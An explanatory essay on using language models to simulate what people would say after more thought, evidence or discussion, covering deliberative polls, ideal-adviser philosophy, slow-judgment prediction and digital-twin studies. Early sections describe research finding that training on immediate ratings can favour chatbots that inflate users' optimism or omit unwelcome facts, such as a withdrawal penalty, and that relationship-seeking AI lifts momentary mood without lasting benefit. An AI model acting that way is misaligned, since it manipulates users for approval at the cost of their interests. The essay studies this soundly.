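# Using language models to simulate what a person would say after more thought or more information

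## What is being simulated, and why

A language model learns statistical patterns from very large amounts of text and uses them to produce new text. Given a description of a person, it can answer questions as that person might. Social scientists use this to imitate survey respondents, and AI developers use it to stand in for the people who rate their products. A more ambitious use is to simulate the answer a person would give after thinking for longer, reading more evidence or discussing the question with others.

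Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant whether to put her savings into a five-year fixed deposit. The assistant recommends the deposit in a clear, friendly reply that leaves out the bank's heavy penalty for early withdrawal, and she rates the advice five out of five. After an uneventful month, she may still give it five because she has had no reason to check the terms. But if somebody showed her the penalty clause this evening, she could lower her rating to two within minutes.

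### Why anyone wants the later answer

A user's immediate rating of a reply is very easy to collect. Developers gather such ratings in bulk for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce the kinds of reply that people rate highly. *RLHS* (2025), a paper on chatbots that advise customers, criticises the timing of these ratings. As far as its authors know, developers who train such chatbots on user feedback ask about satisfaction on the spot, not about whether the decision later suited the user. An immediate rating can only reflect the user's guess about how the decision will turn out, so training can favour a chatbot that makes that guess more optimistic.

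The paper's remedy is "hindsight simulation", in which the user talks to the chatbot, makes a decision and sees a simulated outcome before giving feedback. The feedback can come from a human or from another language model acting as a proxy. With a proxy, the rating depends on a guess about what happens to the woman's savings and another about how she would react. If the simulation wrongly shows her never needing the money early, the rating will be wrong however well the model predicts her reactions.

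Immediate and later measures can favor different systems. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports an experiment that randomly assigned people to AI that either sought or avoided a relationship with them. The relationship-seeking AI left people feeling more positive in the moment, by about 2.5 percentage points, but that lift shrank by 0.12 points a session, and the experiment found no benefit to longer-term psychosocial health. A developer who looked only at the momentary measure would have picked the relationship-seeking version and gained nothing on the longer-term one. The experiment measured mood and health, not second thoughts about advice, so it does not show that people would have withdrawn their approval.

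Pollsters have a similar problem with public policy. Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* describes conventional polls as a record of the public's surface impressions of sound bites and headlines. Citizens have little reason to study trade-offs that one vote will hardly affect, which social scientists call "rational ignorance". Getting their considered views means giving them materials, time and a chance to talk with others, which is slow and expensive even for a few hundred people. Simulation is appealing mostly because it might supply the same answers at very little cost.

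However, a later answer may differ from an earlier one for reasons other than better judgment. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of research on how preferences change, and several of the patterns it describes would affect the woman with the deposit. People often plan to wait for a larger reward instead of taking a smaller, earlier one, then switch to the smaller one when it is close. She might therefore turn against the deposit in a month only because she has seen a holiday she would like to pay for. People also tend to think more highly of an option once they have chosen it, especially if their first preference was weak, so she might defend the deposit because she has already chosen it. Asking people for a preference can also alter it, so the rating form itself might change her answer.

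### The terms, and two kinds of simulation

Five terms recur in this field, and the example supplies a case of each.

- A *persona* is the description of a person that somebody gives to a language model so that it answers as that person. It may run to one line or many pages, and the person need not exist.
- A *digital twin* is a simulation of one real, identifiable respondent. Its makers build it from that person's own earlier answers, an interview or a record of behaviour.
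- The *baseline answer* is what the real person said before any added time, evidence or discussion. Here it is the five out of five.
- The *follow-up answer* is what the same real person says afterwards. It exists only if somebody goes back and asks her.
- The *reflected answer* is the simulated answer of the person after more time, evidence or discussion. The model produces it, and the follow-up answer is the check on it.

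Most work with digital twins simulates people as they are. A researcher withholds some of a person's survey answers from the twin, asks it the same questions and counts how many of its answers match the person's. To simulate what the person would say after reflection, the model must also predict how more thought, new information or a conversation would affect their answers.

A model can have one of those abilities without another. A twin that has learned to repeat her baseline answers will predict her answers well until she changes her mind. Another model might have learned that people generally rate advice lower after finding a hidden penalty, and so predict the average drop well, but be unable to predict whether this woman would disregard the penalty because she never touches her savings. Success at imitating people's current answers is therefore weak evidence that a model can predict what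 they would say after more thought or information.

### A forecast and an ideal

The question "what would she think if she knew more?" can mean two things, and whether anyone can find out that a simulation was wrong depends on which one is meant.

The simulation can be a forecast of what a person will say after a stated procedure. For example, she might read the full terms of the deposit for ten minutes and then rate the advice again. A researcher can record the model's prediction, have her do the reading, and compare the two ratings. If the model predicted two and she gives four, the model was wrong by two points.

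It can also be a request for the view of an ideally informed version of her. Political theorists have used this idea to define a person's interests. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge gave a demanding definition in 1983, quoted in *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics*, a book on opinion surveys. She held that people's interests show in the preferences they would have "if their information were perfect", including the hindsight they would gain by living out the consequences of each choice before making it. The woman would have to live through five years with the deposit, then the same five years without it, and then decide. No one can do this, so there is no follow-up answer to compare with the simulated one. Philosophers also dispute whether a perfectly informed self would have any authority over the actual one.

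It is misleading to present a claim about someone's ideal view as if it had the credibility of a forecast. If a developer says that the model has produced the woman's "considered view", and she reads everything and still disagrees, the developer can always reply that she has not considered enough, so no answer of hers could count against the model. Her answer could prove a forecast wrong, provided that the forecaster fixed the procedure in advance.

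Checking a forecast's accuracy has a limit, because an accurate forecast can still be worthless as guidance. One could predict quite precisely what a person would say after an hour with a persuasive salesman, but nobody would call that her considered view. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) appeals to the legitimacy of a deliberative procedure to explain why its results deserve attention. People who disagree about which way opinion on taxes should move may still agree that balanced materials, rival experts and conversation with opponents are a fair way to move it. Participants also learn something, and if they change their minds, they do so mainly for reasons they themselves accept. Their follow-up answers are therefore a reasonable substitute for the ideal, and one that researchers can observe.

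### Estimating informed opinion from surveys

Political scientists were simulating better-informed citizens well before language models existed. Their tool was regression, a statistical method that estimates how an outcome varies with several characteristics at once. The survey has to record each respondent's opinion, demographic characteristics and score on a test of political knowledge. In a simple version, the analyst fits

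logit P(support) = a + b·D + c·K + d·(D × K)

where D stands for demographic characteristics, K is the knowledge score on a scale from 0 to 1, and the logit is a transformation that keeps the predicted probability between 0 and 1. The last term lets knowledge go with more support in one group and less in another. The analyst then leaves each respondent's D alone, sets K to 1 and reads off a new probability of support. The average of those probabilities is the estimate of "fully informed" public opinion.

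Suppose, for example, that a survey includes 100 retired women who rent their homes, and half of them support a housing bill. Of the twenty with top knowledge scores, 70 percent support it, compared with 45 percent of the other eighty. The method assigns all 100 a 70 percent chance of support. A woman who said no to the bill therefore counts as a probable yes, because most of the better-informed women who share her demographics said yes.

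In "Uninformed Votes" (1996), the political scientist Larry Bartels applied the approach to the American presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. According to his summary in *How smart is the American voter?*, voters' actual choices fell about halfway between the choices he estimated for fully informed voters and the toss of a coin. Althaus (1998), in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, compared simulated "fully informed" opinion on policy questions with the opinion recorded in the American National Election Studies of 1988 and 1992, and found significant distortions. The public looked more progressive on some issues, and more conservative on others, than it would have if everyone had been equally well informed.

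These figures are counterfactual estimates. *Modeling information effects in R with the informationeffects package*, a guide to software for this kind of analysis, describes the goal as estimating how a particular respondent would have responded had she been fully informed, rather than predicting how she might respond. The method therefore aims for an idealized response, using a top score on a knowledge test as a stand-in for perfect information.

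The weak point is inferring that a woman would say yes if informed because informed women like her say yes. People who score well on political knowledge may differ from otherwise similar people in ways the survey did not record. Verbal ability is an obvious example, since it is correlated with knowledge scores and a briefing paper cannot supply it. Some of the gap between informed and uninformed women may therefore have nothing to do with information, and the regression cannot remove the part that comes from unrecorded differences. A language model that answers as "an informed version" of somebody is open to the same doubt, and nobody can read its coefficients as they could a regression's.

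### The deliberative poll

The other precursor is to give people the information and ask them again. In 1988 James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford, came up with the deliberative poll, which surveys a random sample of people before and after they read balanced material, question experts and talk in small groups. According to Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation, the first was held in Manchester in April 1994, when 301 British citizens spent two days considering proposals for dealing with crime. Stanford University says organisers have since held more than 150 in over 50 countries and jurisdictions.

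The organisers first poll a random, representative sample on the issue, then invite its members to meet, typically for a weekend. They send out briefing materials with the arguments for and against each proposal. At the event, trained moderators lead small groups, which work out questions to put to competing experts and politicians in a full session. At the end, the participants answer the original questions again. Fishkin and Luskin describe a Europe-wide poll with three questionnaires, including one on arrival. If the arrival questionnaire repeats earlier questions, researchers can separate changes in answers before the meeting from changes during it.

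Some of the shifts are large. In a 2011 South Korean poll on unification with the North, support for continuing humanitarian aid regardless of the nuclear issue rose from 43 to 78 percent, and support for South Korea having nuclear weapons fell from 53 to 34. In a 2010 British poll, support for making MPs and officials fully disclose their communications with lobbyists fell from 89 to 59 percent, although informed citizens might be expected to favour more transparency. Even within one topic, it can be hard to guess which way opinion will move. After a 2007 poll in Sofia on policy towards the Roma, agreement that Roma should live in separate neighbourhoods fell from 43 to 21 percent, while agreement that Roma neighbourhoods breed crime and disease rose from 60 to 69. Stanford University publishes these as selected results, so they are a poor guide to how far opinion usually moves, but they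 give reason not to assume that more information moves people uniformly in a liberal direction, or in any other.

Stanford presents the changes as the conclusions that the public would reach with more information and engagement, which goes a step beyond the data. The organisers observe what a few hundred people said after one event with one set of briefing papers, and any claim about everyone else is an inference from that sample. For the participants themselves, each poll provides a real baseline answer and a real follow-up answer, which is exactly what a test of simulated reflection needs.

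Sturgis (2003), in *Knowledge and collective preferences*, applied both approaches to the same respondents, comparing regression estimates of their informed opinion with the results of a deliberative poll. Both methods showed that political awareness strongly affected the preferences individuals expressed on a range of prominent issues. Many of the individual shifts cancelled out, so collective opinion usually moved only modestly, though it moved substantially on a significant minority of issues. A method can get the public's informed opinion roughly right while being wrong about a great many individuals, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in the average. A digital twin of one person, such as the woman with the deposit, has to be right about that person, so averaging can't offset its errors.

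The form of the extra information also changes the result. Hewitt and colleagues had 4,088 Americans chat with one of six language models. Three quarters of them discussed proposals from a set of 65 that four earlier deliberative polls had covered, and the rest, a control group, talked about travel. The models were only conversation partners, and real people gave all the answers. Average opinion on the proposals tended to shift in the same direction as in the deliberative polls, but the effects on disagreement differed. In the polls, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican narrowed by 0.31 points on a 0-to-10 scale, while after the chats it hardly changed. The overall spread of opinion shrank in the polls and grew slightly after the chats, though not clearly more than in the control group. A ten-minute chat with a model and a structured discussion with political opponents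 both count as "more information", and the same person could reasonably come out of them with different views. A forecast therefore has to specify which one it is about before anyone can check it.

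## Choosing the kind of reflection and collecting the real follow-up answers

The result for the woman with the fixed deposit can depend on at least five choices about what happens between her first and second ratings.

- How much longer does she think? Ten minutes may be enough to read the terms, but not to work out whether she is likely to need the money within five years.
- What evidence does she see, and who selects it? The bank's leaflet, a consumer group's warning and a table of rival accounts could all be accurate and still push her in different directions. Whoever picks among them has some control over her answer.
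- Does she talk to anyone? Another saver may raise something she would have missed. A confident sister may simply make her reluctant to disagree.
- Does she learn how things turned out? If interest rates collapse next year, the deposit will look clever, even though the assistant still failed to mention the penalty. Her rating would then partly measure luck.
- When does somebody ask her again? Straight after reading, the penalty is fresh in her mind. Six months later she may have forgotten it, and a lost job or a pay rise may have changed what she needs from her savings.

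Two sensible ways of setting up the reflection can produce different answers. Suppose she spends ten minutes this evening reading the full terms alone. She finds the penalty clause, decides that the assistant left out the one thing she needed to know, and lowers her rating from five to two. Now suppose she instead spends an hour reading the same terms and a table of rival accounts, then talks to two other savers. She sees from the table that accounts without a penalty pay a percentage point less. One of the savers says that a penalty is the only thing that has ever stopped him from spending his savings. She recognises herself in that and rates the advice four.

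Nobody misled her in either case. The hour is more thorough, while the ten minutes are closer to what a careful customer would do, and either the two or the four could be called "her considered answer". A model can produce a reflected answer for each procedure, but she can give an untainted follow-up answer for only one, because she can't unread the terms.

### The ideally informed adviser

One way to avoid choosing among limited procedures is to remove the limits. Several philosophers have defined what is good for a person as, roughly, what she would want if she knew everything relevant. In a well-known version from *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) imagines giving an actual person, A, complete knowledge of her body, mind, circumstances and history, along with unlimited powers of thought and imagination. He calls this improved person A+.

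Railton asks what A+ would want A to want, if A+ were to find herself in A's position. He doesn't ask what A+ wants for herself, because her situation is so different from A's. For example, A+ has no desire for more information, because she already has it all. Philosophers call theories of this kind ideal-adviser accounts, since A+ acts as an adviser to A.

Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels wretched and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie does not realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want him to want clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for him. In Railton's view, facts about Lonnie's body and circumstances make this true, and the informed Lonnie's opinion only reflects those facts.

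The account fits a familiar doubt. People sometimes suspect they want something only because they know too little about it, and they would be reassured to learn that they would still want it if they had all the facts.

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, summarizes the core of an objection that Sobel shares with the philosopher Connie Rosati. To be fully informed, the adviser would have to know what events are like for people leading very different lives, which she could learn only by experiencing the events from those people's points of view. To compare the lives, she would have to occupy all of those points of view at once, but some are incompatible.

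Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's article from the same year, uses a choice between ice cream flavors to explain the difficulty. Someone can compare licorice and peach because her tastes stay the same whichever she chooses. But if she is deciding whether to become alert to other people's feelings or stay stubbornly blind to them, she is choosing what sort of person to be. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would need a character so changeable that she would have no settled personality with which to prefer one.

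Rosati's other objection is that even if such an adviser could exist, the actual person might have no reason to listen to her. Norlin gives the case of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. To understand what this does to the friends, her adviser must be able to feel their discomfort. If the woman herself lacks that empathy, she may not care what the adviser wants, and could say that the adviser is not really her. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed version of her would want it.

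These objections have not ended the dispute. Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that an ideal adviser is very hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. According to Shemmer, Rosati allows that an informed standpoint could have authority if it addresses the concerns that led the person to seek it. A thesis called *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* defends the full-information account against Rosati by counting a person's ideals about who to be among that person's existing motives. Critics also continue to raise new objections, as Zhuang (2025) does in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*.

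Simulated reflection can avoid much of this trouble by not requiring the person to know everything about her options. As Norlin points out, Rosati's arguments apply to accounts that do require this. They have much less force if "informed" means knowing what she is capable of knowing, and Rosati herself writes of "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. The woman can spend an hour reading the terms of a deposit without having to live several lives. She keeps the same tastes and loyalties, and can say for herself whether she accepts the result.

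The reply gives no reason to choose one limited procedure over another, such as the hour that ends in a four over the ten minutes that end in a two. Researchers could ask the woman beforehand which procedure she would trust, and her consent would be some reason to use it, but she would be making that choice before reflecting.

The order in which a person learns the facts may also matter. Railton suggests that one might work out A+'s desires by adding a little information at a time, provided that the order makes no difference in the end, and he calls that "a big 'if'". A woman who reads about the penalty first may distrust whatever the bank says next, including the good interest rate. If she reads about the rate first, she may accept the penalty as a fair condition for getting it. A limited procedure has to present the facts in some order, and its designer may choose one without noticing.

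Even a little information can occasionally change a person in ways her earlier self would reject. Shemmer imagines an informed self who undergoes a religious conversion, which the evidence permits but does not require, and who then wants the actual person to convert too. He argues that the informed self's advice must be justifiable in principle to the actual person, or at least to someone she has good reason to trust. By that standard, a prediction that she would change her mind is not enough to act on. She also needs a reason she could accept, which a rating of two alone does not provide.

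### An early attempt to predict slower answers

The simplest procedure is to give people more time. Before capable language models existed, researchers at the University of Oxford and Ought, an organisation that worked on using machine learning for deliberation, tried to predict what people would say with more time. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) calls a quick answer a fast judgment and one that may involve reasoning, research or discussion a slow judgment. Slow judgments take a lot of work to collect, and Ought's project page, *Predicting Slow Judgments*, gives the example of five hours' work for a single training label. The researchers hoped to collect many fast judgments and a few slow ones, and have an algorithm learn how the two are related.

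The study used two tasks. In the Fermi task, named after a style of back-of-the-envelope estimation, people judged whether one quantity was smaller than another, such as whether the driving distance from London to Amsterdam is under 371 miles. They could calculate but not look anything up. In the Politifact task, they judged whether a statement by an American politician or journalist was true, and could search the web. Professional fact-checkers had already ruled on each statement. In both tasks, people answered with a probability from 0 to 1.

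#### The pilot

*Predicting Slow Judgment*, a set of slides by Evans for a 2017 workshop, describes a pilot that recruited 250 people per task from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each task had 500 questions, and people gave four successive answers to each. The cumulative time limits were 5, 20, 80 and 320 seconds for the Fermi task and 20, 60, 180 and 540 seconds for the Politifact task. Most people used far less time than they were allowed.

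They seldom crossed 50 percent. On Politifact questions they did so 12 percent of the time in the second period, 11 percent in the third and 5 percent in the fourth, and the figures for Fermi questions were similar. Accuracy rose between the quickest and slowest judgments from 59 to 79 percent on Fermi questions, but only from 56 to 65 percent on Politifact questions.

Confidence also rose, and on Politifact it rose too fast. Measured by squared error, which penalizes confident wrong answers heavily, people's Politifact answers tended to get worse with more time. A good forecast of those slow judgments would have had to predict that people would become more confident in wrong answers.

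#### The main dataset

For the main study, the researchers recruited volunteers through social media after struggling to find a way to pay Mechanical Turk workers that encouraged honest effort without encouraging them to look up the Fermi answers. Volunteers had 15 seconds for a fast Fermi judgment, another 60 for a medium one and another 180 for a slow one. The Politifact periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds.

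The Fermi data contained 18,577 judgments by 619 people on 2,379 questions, and the Politifact data contained 7,974 judgments by 594 people on 1,769 statements. A third of the Fermi judgments were slow. Volunteers answered an average of 12.9 questions in the Fermi task and 6.4 in the Politifact task, but the median was five in both, so there was very little data on most individuals.

The algorithms had to predict each person's slow judgment, whether or not it was correct. Their score was

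error = (1/|T|) · Σ [h(q, u, slow) − ĥ(q, u, slow)]²

where T is the set of question-and-person pairs held back for testing, h is the judgment that person u really gave on question q, and ĥ is the prediction. To imitate a budget that pays mostly for fast judgments, the researchers also hid many slow judgments from the training data. Light masking left 10 percent of the question-and-person pairs with a slow judgment, and heavy masking left 3 percent.

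Most of the methods came from collaborative filtering, which recommender systems use to predict one person's ratings from other people's. The nearest-neighbour version finds people with similar answers. Singular value decomposition (SVD) summarises the table of people and questions with a few hidden factors. Two neural networks learned a numerical profile for each person and each question, and one assumed that judgments change linearly over time. A hierarchical Bayesian regression pooled everybody's judgments on a question and ignored who had made them.

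For comparison, a "clairvoyant" model predicted that everyone would give the true answer with full confidence. A "clairvoyant mean" model also used the true answers, but predicted the average probability that people give to true statements when the statement was true, and to false statements when it was false.

| Mean squared error (lower is better) | Fermi, no masking | Fermi, light | Fermi, heavy | Politifact, no masking | Politifact, light | Politifact, heavy |
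|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.115 | 0.125 | 0.134 | 0.127 | 0.130 | 0.133 |
| SVD | 0.102 | 0.113 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.126 | 0.127 |
| Neural, straight-line | 0.137 | 0.141 | 0.141 | 0.131 | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| Neural | 0.136 | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.131 | 0.129 |
| Hierarchical regression | 0.098 | 0.107 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.126 | 0.127 |
| Clairvoyant | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.242 | 0.242 |
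| Clairvoyant mean | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| Always 50 percent | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.137 |

The gains over guessing 50 percent every time were small. The square root of each error gives a typical miss in percentage points. On Politifact, the best ordinary algorithm missed by about 35 points, compared with 37 for guessing 50 percent. On Fermi, the figures were 31 and 37. The hierarchical regression did best or nearly best throughout, although it had no information about the individual whose answer it was predicting, so what the algorithms had learned was mostly about the questions.

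The clairvoyant model did worst by a wide margin. After four minutes of thought, people are often unsure and sometimes wrong, so a forecaster who assumes they will reach the truth will do badly. A modern language model that knows the right answer could make the same mistake.

The table lacks a no-change baseline, which would predict that everyone repeats their fast judgment. For four out of five held-out judgments, the algorithms could not see the person's fast judgment on the same question because the researchers had removed it from the training data. The project therefore provides little evidence about how well a person's second answer can be predicted from their first.

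#### Why it disappointed

Evans and colleagues say that their dataset has serious limitations and is unlikely to be a good testing ground. Slow judgments were more accurate than fast ones, but by less than the researchers had hoped. They suggest choosing tasks that need more thought and research, and in which a little extra work makes the answer a little better.

They also could not tell real differences between people from noise. They ranked participants by their accuracy on a random half of the Fermi data, then checked the same people's accuracy on the other half. They could not rule out that the best two-thirds were all equally accurate, which left the algorithms with few individual differences to learn. They recommend collecting much more data per person, adding practice questions and asking for richer answers than a probability. Participants had been nearly certain on many questions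 and close to 50 percent on many others, so their probabilities gave little detail.

Finally, the algorithms could not use the content of the questions. Each task had fewer than 2,500 questions, so the language models of the time tended to memorise the training data. The researchers expected a strong language and reasoning model to improve the predictions, and such models now exist. But they don't remove the noise in people's answers, and a dataset with a median of five questions per person would still be poorly suited to finding individual differences.

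### Running a follow-up study

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model can predict how 400 bank customers will rate the assistant's advice after reading the terms of the deposit. Before any customer sees the terms, the researchers first save the baseline answers and everything else the simulator may use, such as interviews and earlier survey answers. An interview recorded afterwards might contain the remark "I wish I'd known about the penalty", and a digital twin built from it would be copying the follow-up answer. The researchers should also fix the procedure in writing, including the wording of the question and the date of the second rating.

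Next they randomly assign 200 customers to read the terms and the other 200 to a control group, which receives nothing and rates the advice again on the same day as the readers. Suppose the average rating starts at 4.5 in both groups, then falls to 3.0 among the readers and 4.2 in the control group. People who felt unusually generous on the first day tend to give a lower rating on the second, whatever they read in between. Of the readers' 1.5-point drop, 0.3 would probably have happened anyway, and the terms account for about 1.2. Without the control group, the researchers would attribute the whole drop to reflection and penalize a model that had correctly predicted 1.2.

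The subtraction works only for the average. If one reader's rating drops from five to four, we can't tell from those two ratings whether the penalty clause changed her rating or she would have said four that day anyway. Evans and colleagues gave every participant the same extra time, so they couldn't make this comparison even for the average.

If the control group does nothing, researchers also can't rule out that spending fifteen minutes on the subject in any way would have lowered the ratings. A better control group might read something of similar length about another product, much as Hewitt and colleagues had their control group chat about travel.

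Rating the advice at the start can change people's later answers. If resources allow, researchers should add a third group that reads the terms without rating the advice first. If this group's ratings clearly differ from those of the readers who did rate it first, the initial rating probably influenced the follow-up answers.

Researchers should record what each person does during the procedure, since most people in the 2017 pilot stopped well before their time ran out. A customer who skimmed the terms for forty seconds has not done the ten minutes of reading that the simulator is meant to simulate. Evans and colleagues suggest recording people's searches and having them write out their reasoning, which would also give a model more to learn from than the final number.

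The follow-up question should use the same words and scale as the first, and the researchers should not show people their earlier rating. In the 2018 study, people revised a single answer as time passed and could keep it by doing nothing. That may be one reason their fast and slow judgments were so similar.

Some people will not return for the follow-up. Suppose the readers' average of 3.0 comes from only 150 of the 200 because the other 50 never came back. The true average would be 2.5 if all 50 were furious about the penalty and would have given one, or 3.5 if they were all content and would have given five. A model that predicts 2.6 for the whole group might therefore be nearly right or badly wrong. The researchers should report how many people left each group, when they left, and what their baseline answers were. It is mildly reassuring if those who left and those who stayed gave similar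 baseline answers, but the researchers still wouldn't know how the missing people reacted to the terms.

Last, the follow-up answers have to stay hidden from the simulator and from anyone who adjusts it until the predictions are final. A developer who tries twenty prompts and keeps the one that best matches the answers will have fitted the prompt to some of the noise in them. If the model needs to learn from real examples of changed minds, those should come from other customers, and also from other questions if the developer wants to claim that the method works on new ones. Evans and colleagues drew their test judgments at random from the whole dataset, so the same people and questions could appear in both training and testing. That fairly tests whether a model can fill gaps in a survey that many people have already answered, which is easier than predicting answers to a question nobody has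 yet asked.

A language model's original training data may also have included the follow-up answers. Organisers have published the results of many deliberative polls, and a model could reproduce a published shift in opinion without predicting it. Researchers can rule this out by collecting follow-up answers after the model's training has ended and keeping them private.

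## Building the simulated person and giving it time, evidence or discussion

Once the researchers have put the real follow-up answers out of reach, they can build the simulated customers. Each simulation needs a description of a person and a substitute for the ten minutes she spends reading the terms. There is far more evidence on how to describe the person than on how to simulate the reading.

### What to tell the model about her

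The easiest description of a person to put together is a list of demographic facts, such as her age, job and region. Thousands of people share any such list, and they would all get the same persona. Her earlier survey answers narrow it down. For example, she may have said that she likes to keep some money within reach. A long interview can bring out things that no questionnaire asked about. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) mentions a project that built digital twins from two-hour interviews, which came to about 6,500 words per person.

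Her past judgments may be even more useful if they include her reasons. If she once gave a phone contract two out of five because nobody had told her about the exit fee, the developer has a good hint about how she will react to a hidden penalty.

The developer must also decide how to supply the record. The prompt can contain all of it word for word, a summary, or a structured profile that sorts it under fixed headings. With retrieval, a search program picks out only the few entries that look relevant to the question, such as the phone contract. Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on people's records.

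### Original answers or a summary

Kinzinger and Hartmann compared several of these choices on the same people. They took 949 questions from the 2023 wave of the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey that began in 1984, and built twins of 500 participants. They kept back 183 questions for testing. Every twin received the answers to 38 demographic questions, and the other 728 were available to add. The researchers ranked these by normalised entropy, which measures how evenly people's answers spread across the options:

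H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x) / log₂ k

Here p(x) is the share of people who chose option x, and k is the number of options. H is 0 if everybody gives the same answer and 1 if all the options are equally popular. The twins had five depths. The first used only demographics, and each later depth added another quarter of the ranked questions.

The study ran the twins on three models that anyone can download. The models received each record as either the original questions and answers or a narrative summary, and they either answered at once or wrote out their reasoning first. The study tested 60 combinations of settings and collected more than 2.1 million answers.

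Accuracy gave partial credit for close answers, so a twin that answered 6 when the person had answered 5 on a seven-point scale scored 0.833. Correlation measured whether people who gave higher answers had twins that gave higher answers. The table shows accuracy, then correlation, at the lowest and highest depths.

| Model and record | Summary, direct | Original answers, direct | Summary, reasoning | Original answers, reasoning |
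|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, demographics | 0.708 / 0.253 | 0.706 / 0.265 | 0.683 / 0.272 | 0.717 / 0.299 |
| Qwen 3, full record | 0.759 / 0.489 | 0.762 / 0.504 | 0.743 / 0.582 | 0.767 / 0.590 |
| Gemma 4, demographics | 0.679 / 0.329 | 0.722 / 0.327 | 0.645 / 0.278 | 0.748 / 0.362 |
| Gemma 4, full record | 0.725 / 0.446 | 0.773 / 0.491 | 0.703 / 0.532 | 0.788 / 0.502 |
| Ministral 3, demographics | 0.613 / 0.250 | 0.687 / 0.277 | 0.651 / 0.286 | 0.684 / 0.265 |
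| Ministral 3, full record | 0.657 / 0.484 | 0.755 / 0.470 | 0.678 / 0.506 | 0.756 / 0.491 |

The 728 extra answers raised accuracy by only about 5 percentage points on average, but raised correlation by about 0.22. A twin can be fairly accurate by staying close to the typical answer, but correlation improves only if the twins differ from one another in the ways the real people do. Qwen 3 scored 65 to 66 percent with no information about the person and 76 percent with the full record in the same setting. The extra answers helped most on questions where the person's answer was not the obvious one.

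The number of questions mattered more than the choice of questions. Questions picked at random worked about as well as those with the highest entropy. The last quarter of the record barely raised the average correlation, and in one setting Gemma's correlation fell by 0.04.

Format made a surprisingly large difference for two of the models. When it reasoned first, Gemma was more accurate with only demographics, given as questions and answers, than with a summary of the full record. Summaries made it less clear where an answer fell on the scale. One participant said that a statement about getting annoyed at interruptions did "not apply at all", the lowest of six points, but the summary reported only that she does not get annoyed. The original answers used nearly three times as many tokens as the summaries. Tokens are the fragments of text by which providers usually charge. Using the original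 answers improved Qwen's accuracy by less than a point on average, which could have been chance.

Having the models write out their reasoning left accuracy roughly unchanged. It improved correlation for Qwen and Gemma but not for Ministral, and it made the models 3 to 21 times slower. The spread of the twins' answers was close to the human spread for Qwen (average ratio 0.99), a little too narrow for Gemma (0.88) and a little too wide for Ministral (1.07).

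These results overstate how well language models can simulate opinions. Only about seven of the 183 test questions (4 percent) concerned attitudes, values or personality. Many others were about work, housing, income or migration, where one fact about a person often predicts another. All the answers also came from the same survey wave, so the study doesn't show whether a richer record would help predict a change of mind.

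### A structured profile

*Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (Ye, Deng and Candogan, 2026) sorts a person's survey history into three categories. Background covers who the person is, what they know and what they believe. Decision procedure covers how they reason when uncertain, and evaluation covers what they value, including their attitudes to risk and price. For example, a woman's profile might record that she understands compound interest, tends to accept the first reasonable offer, and would give up some interest for access to her money.

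One model wrote the profiles from the full survey transcripts, and two others, gpt-5.4-nano and gpt-5.4-mini, used the profiles to predict answers that the first model had not seen. The test covered 100 people from Twin-2K-500, a survey dataset made for building digital twins. Both models predicted better from the structured profile than from the full transcript, by 1.27 percentage points for nano and 1.19 for mini.

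Some of that gain might come from the text being shorter, so Ye and colleagues had the same model write an unstructured profile of equal length for each person. The structured profile was still ahead by 1.05 points on nano, but its 0.57-point lead on mini could have been due to chance. Subtracting these leads from the earlier gains puts the unstructured profile ahead of the transcript by about 0.2 points on nano and 0.6 on mini. In the German study, summaries usually did worse than the original answers. The two studies used different models, questions and instructions for writing summaries, so a developer would have to repeat the comparison on her own data.

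Most of the gain came from the evaluation part. Adding it to the other two parts raised accuracy by 1.44 points on nano and 1.22 on mini, but it also made the profile longer, and the comparison did not control for length. Letting the profile writer infer more from the same answers brought no clear benefit.

The overall gains depend heavily on one task, which asked whether people would buy a product at a given price and accounted for a third of the scored answers. When Ye and colleagues weighted all 17 tasks equally, the only overall advantage that remained significant was over the transcript on mini.

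The decision-procedure part added little, but nobody in this test received new information between answers. The part may be more valuable when people do, since how somebody reasons seems important for predicting how she will reconsider.

### Past judgments and the reasons for them

*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested a record much closer to the woman's rating of her advice. In the study, 32 trained evaluators compared pairs of chatbot replies for helpfulness or harmlessness, choosing one reply or neither. They then watched a replay of their session and explained their choices aloud. The software also logged their clicks and how long they looked at each part of the screen.

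To predict an evaluator's next judgment, the researchers included one to eight of that person's past judgments in the prompt as examples. Across all settings, adding the examples improved the models' accuracy by only 2.8 percentage points for harmlessness and 1.4 for helpfulness. The best consistent setting, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples and their reasons, reached 58.1 percent on harmlessness and 55.8 percent on helpfulness, gains of 9.9 and 5.8 points.

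Spoken reasons improved predictions on average, while the click logs often made them worse. Reasons took around five times as long to collect, and an explanation given afterwards may be partly a rationalisation. But a language model can more easily use a sentence about what someone cared about than a list of clicks.

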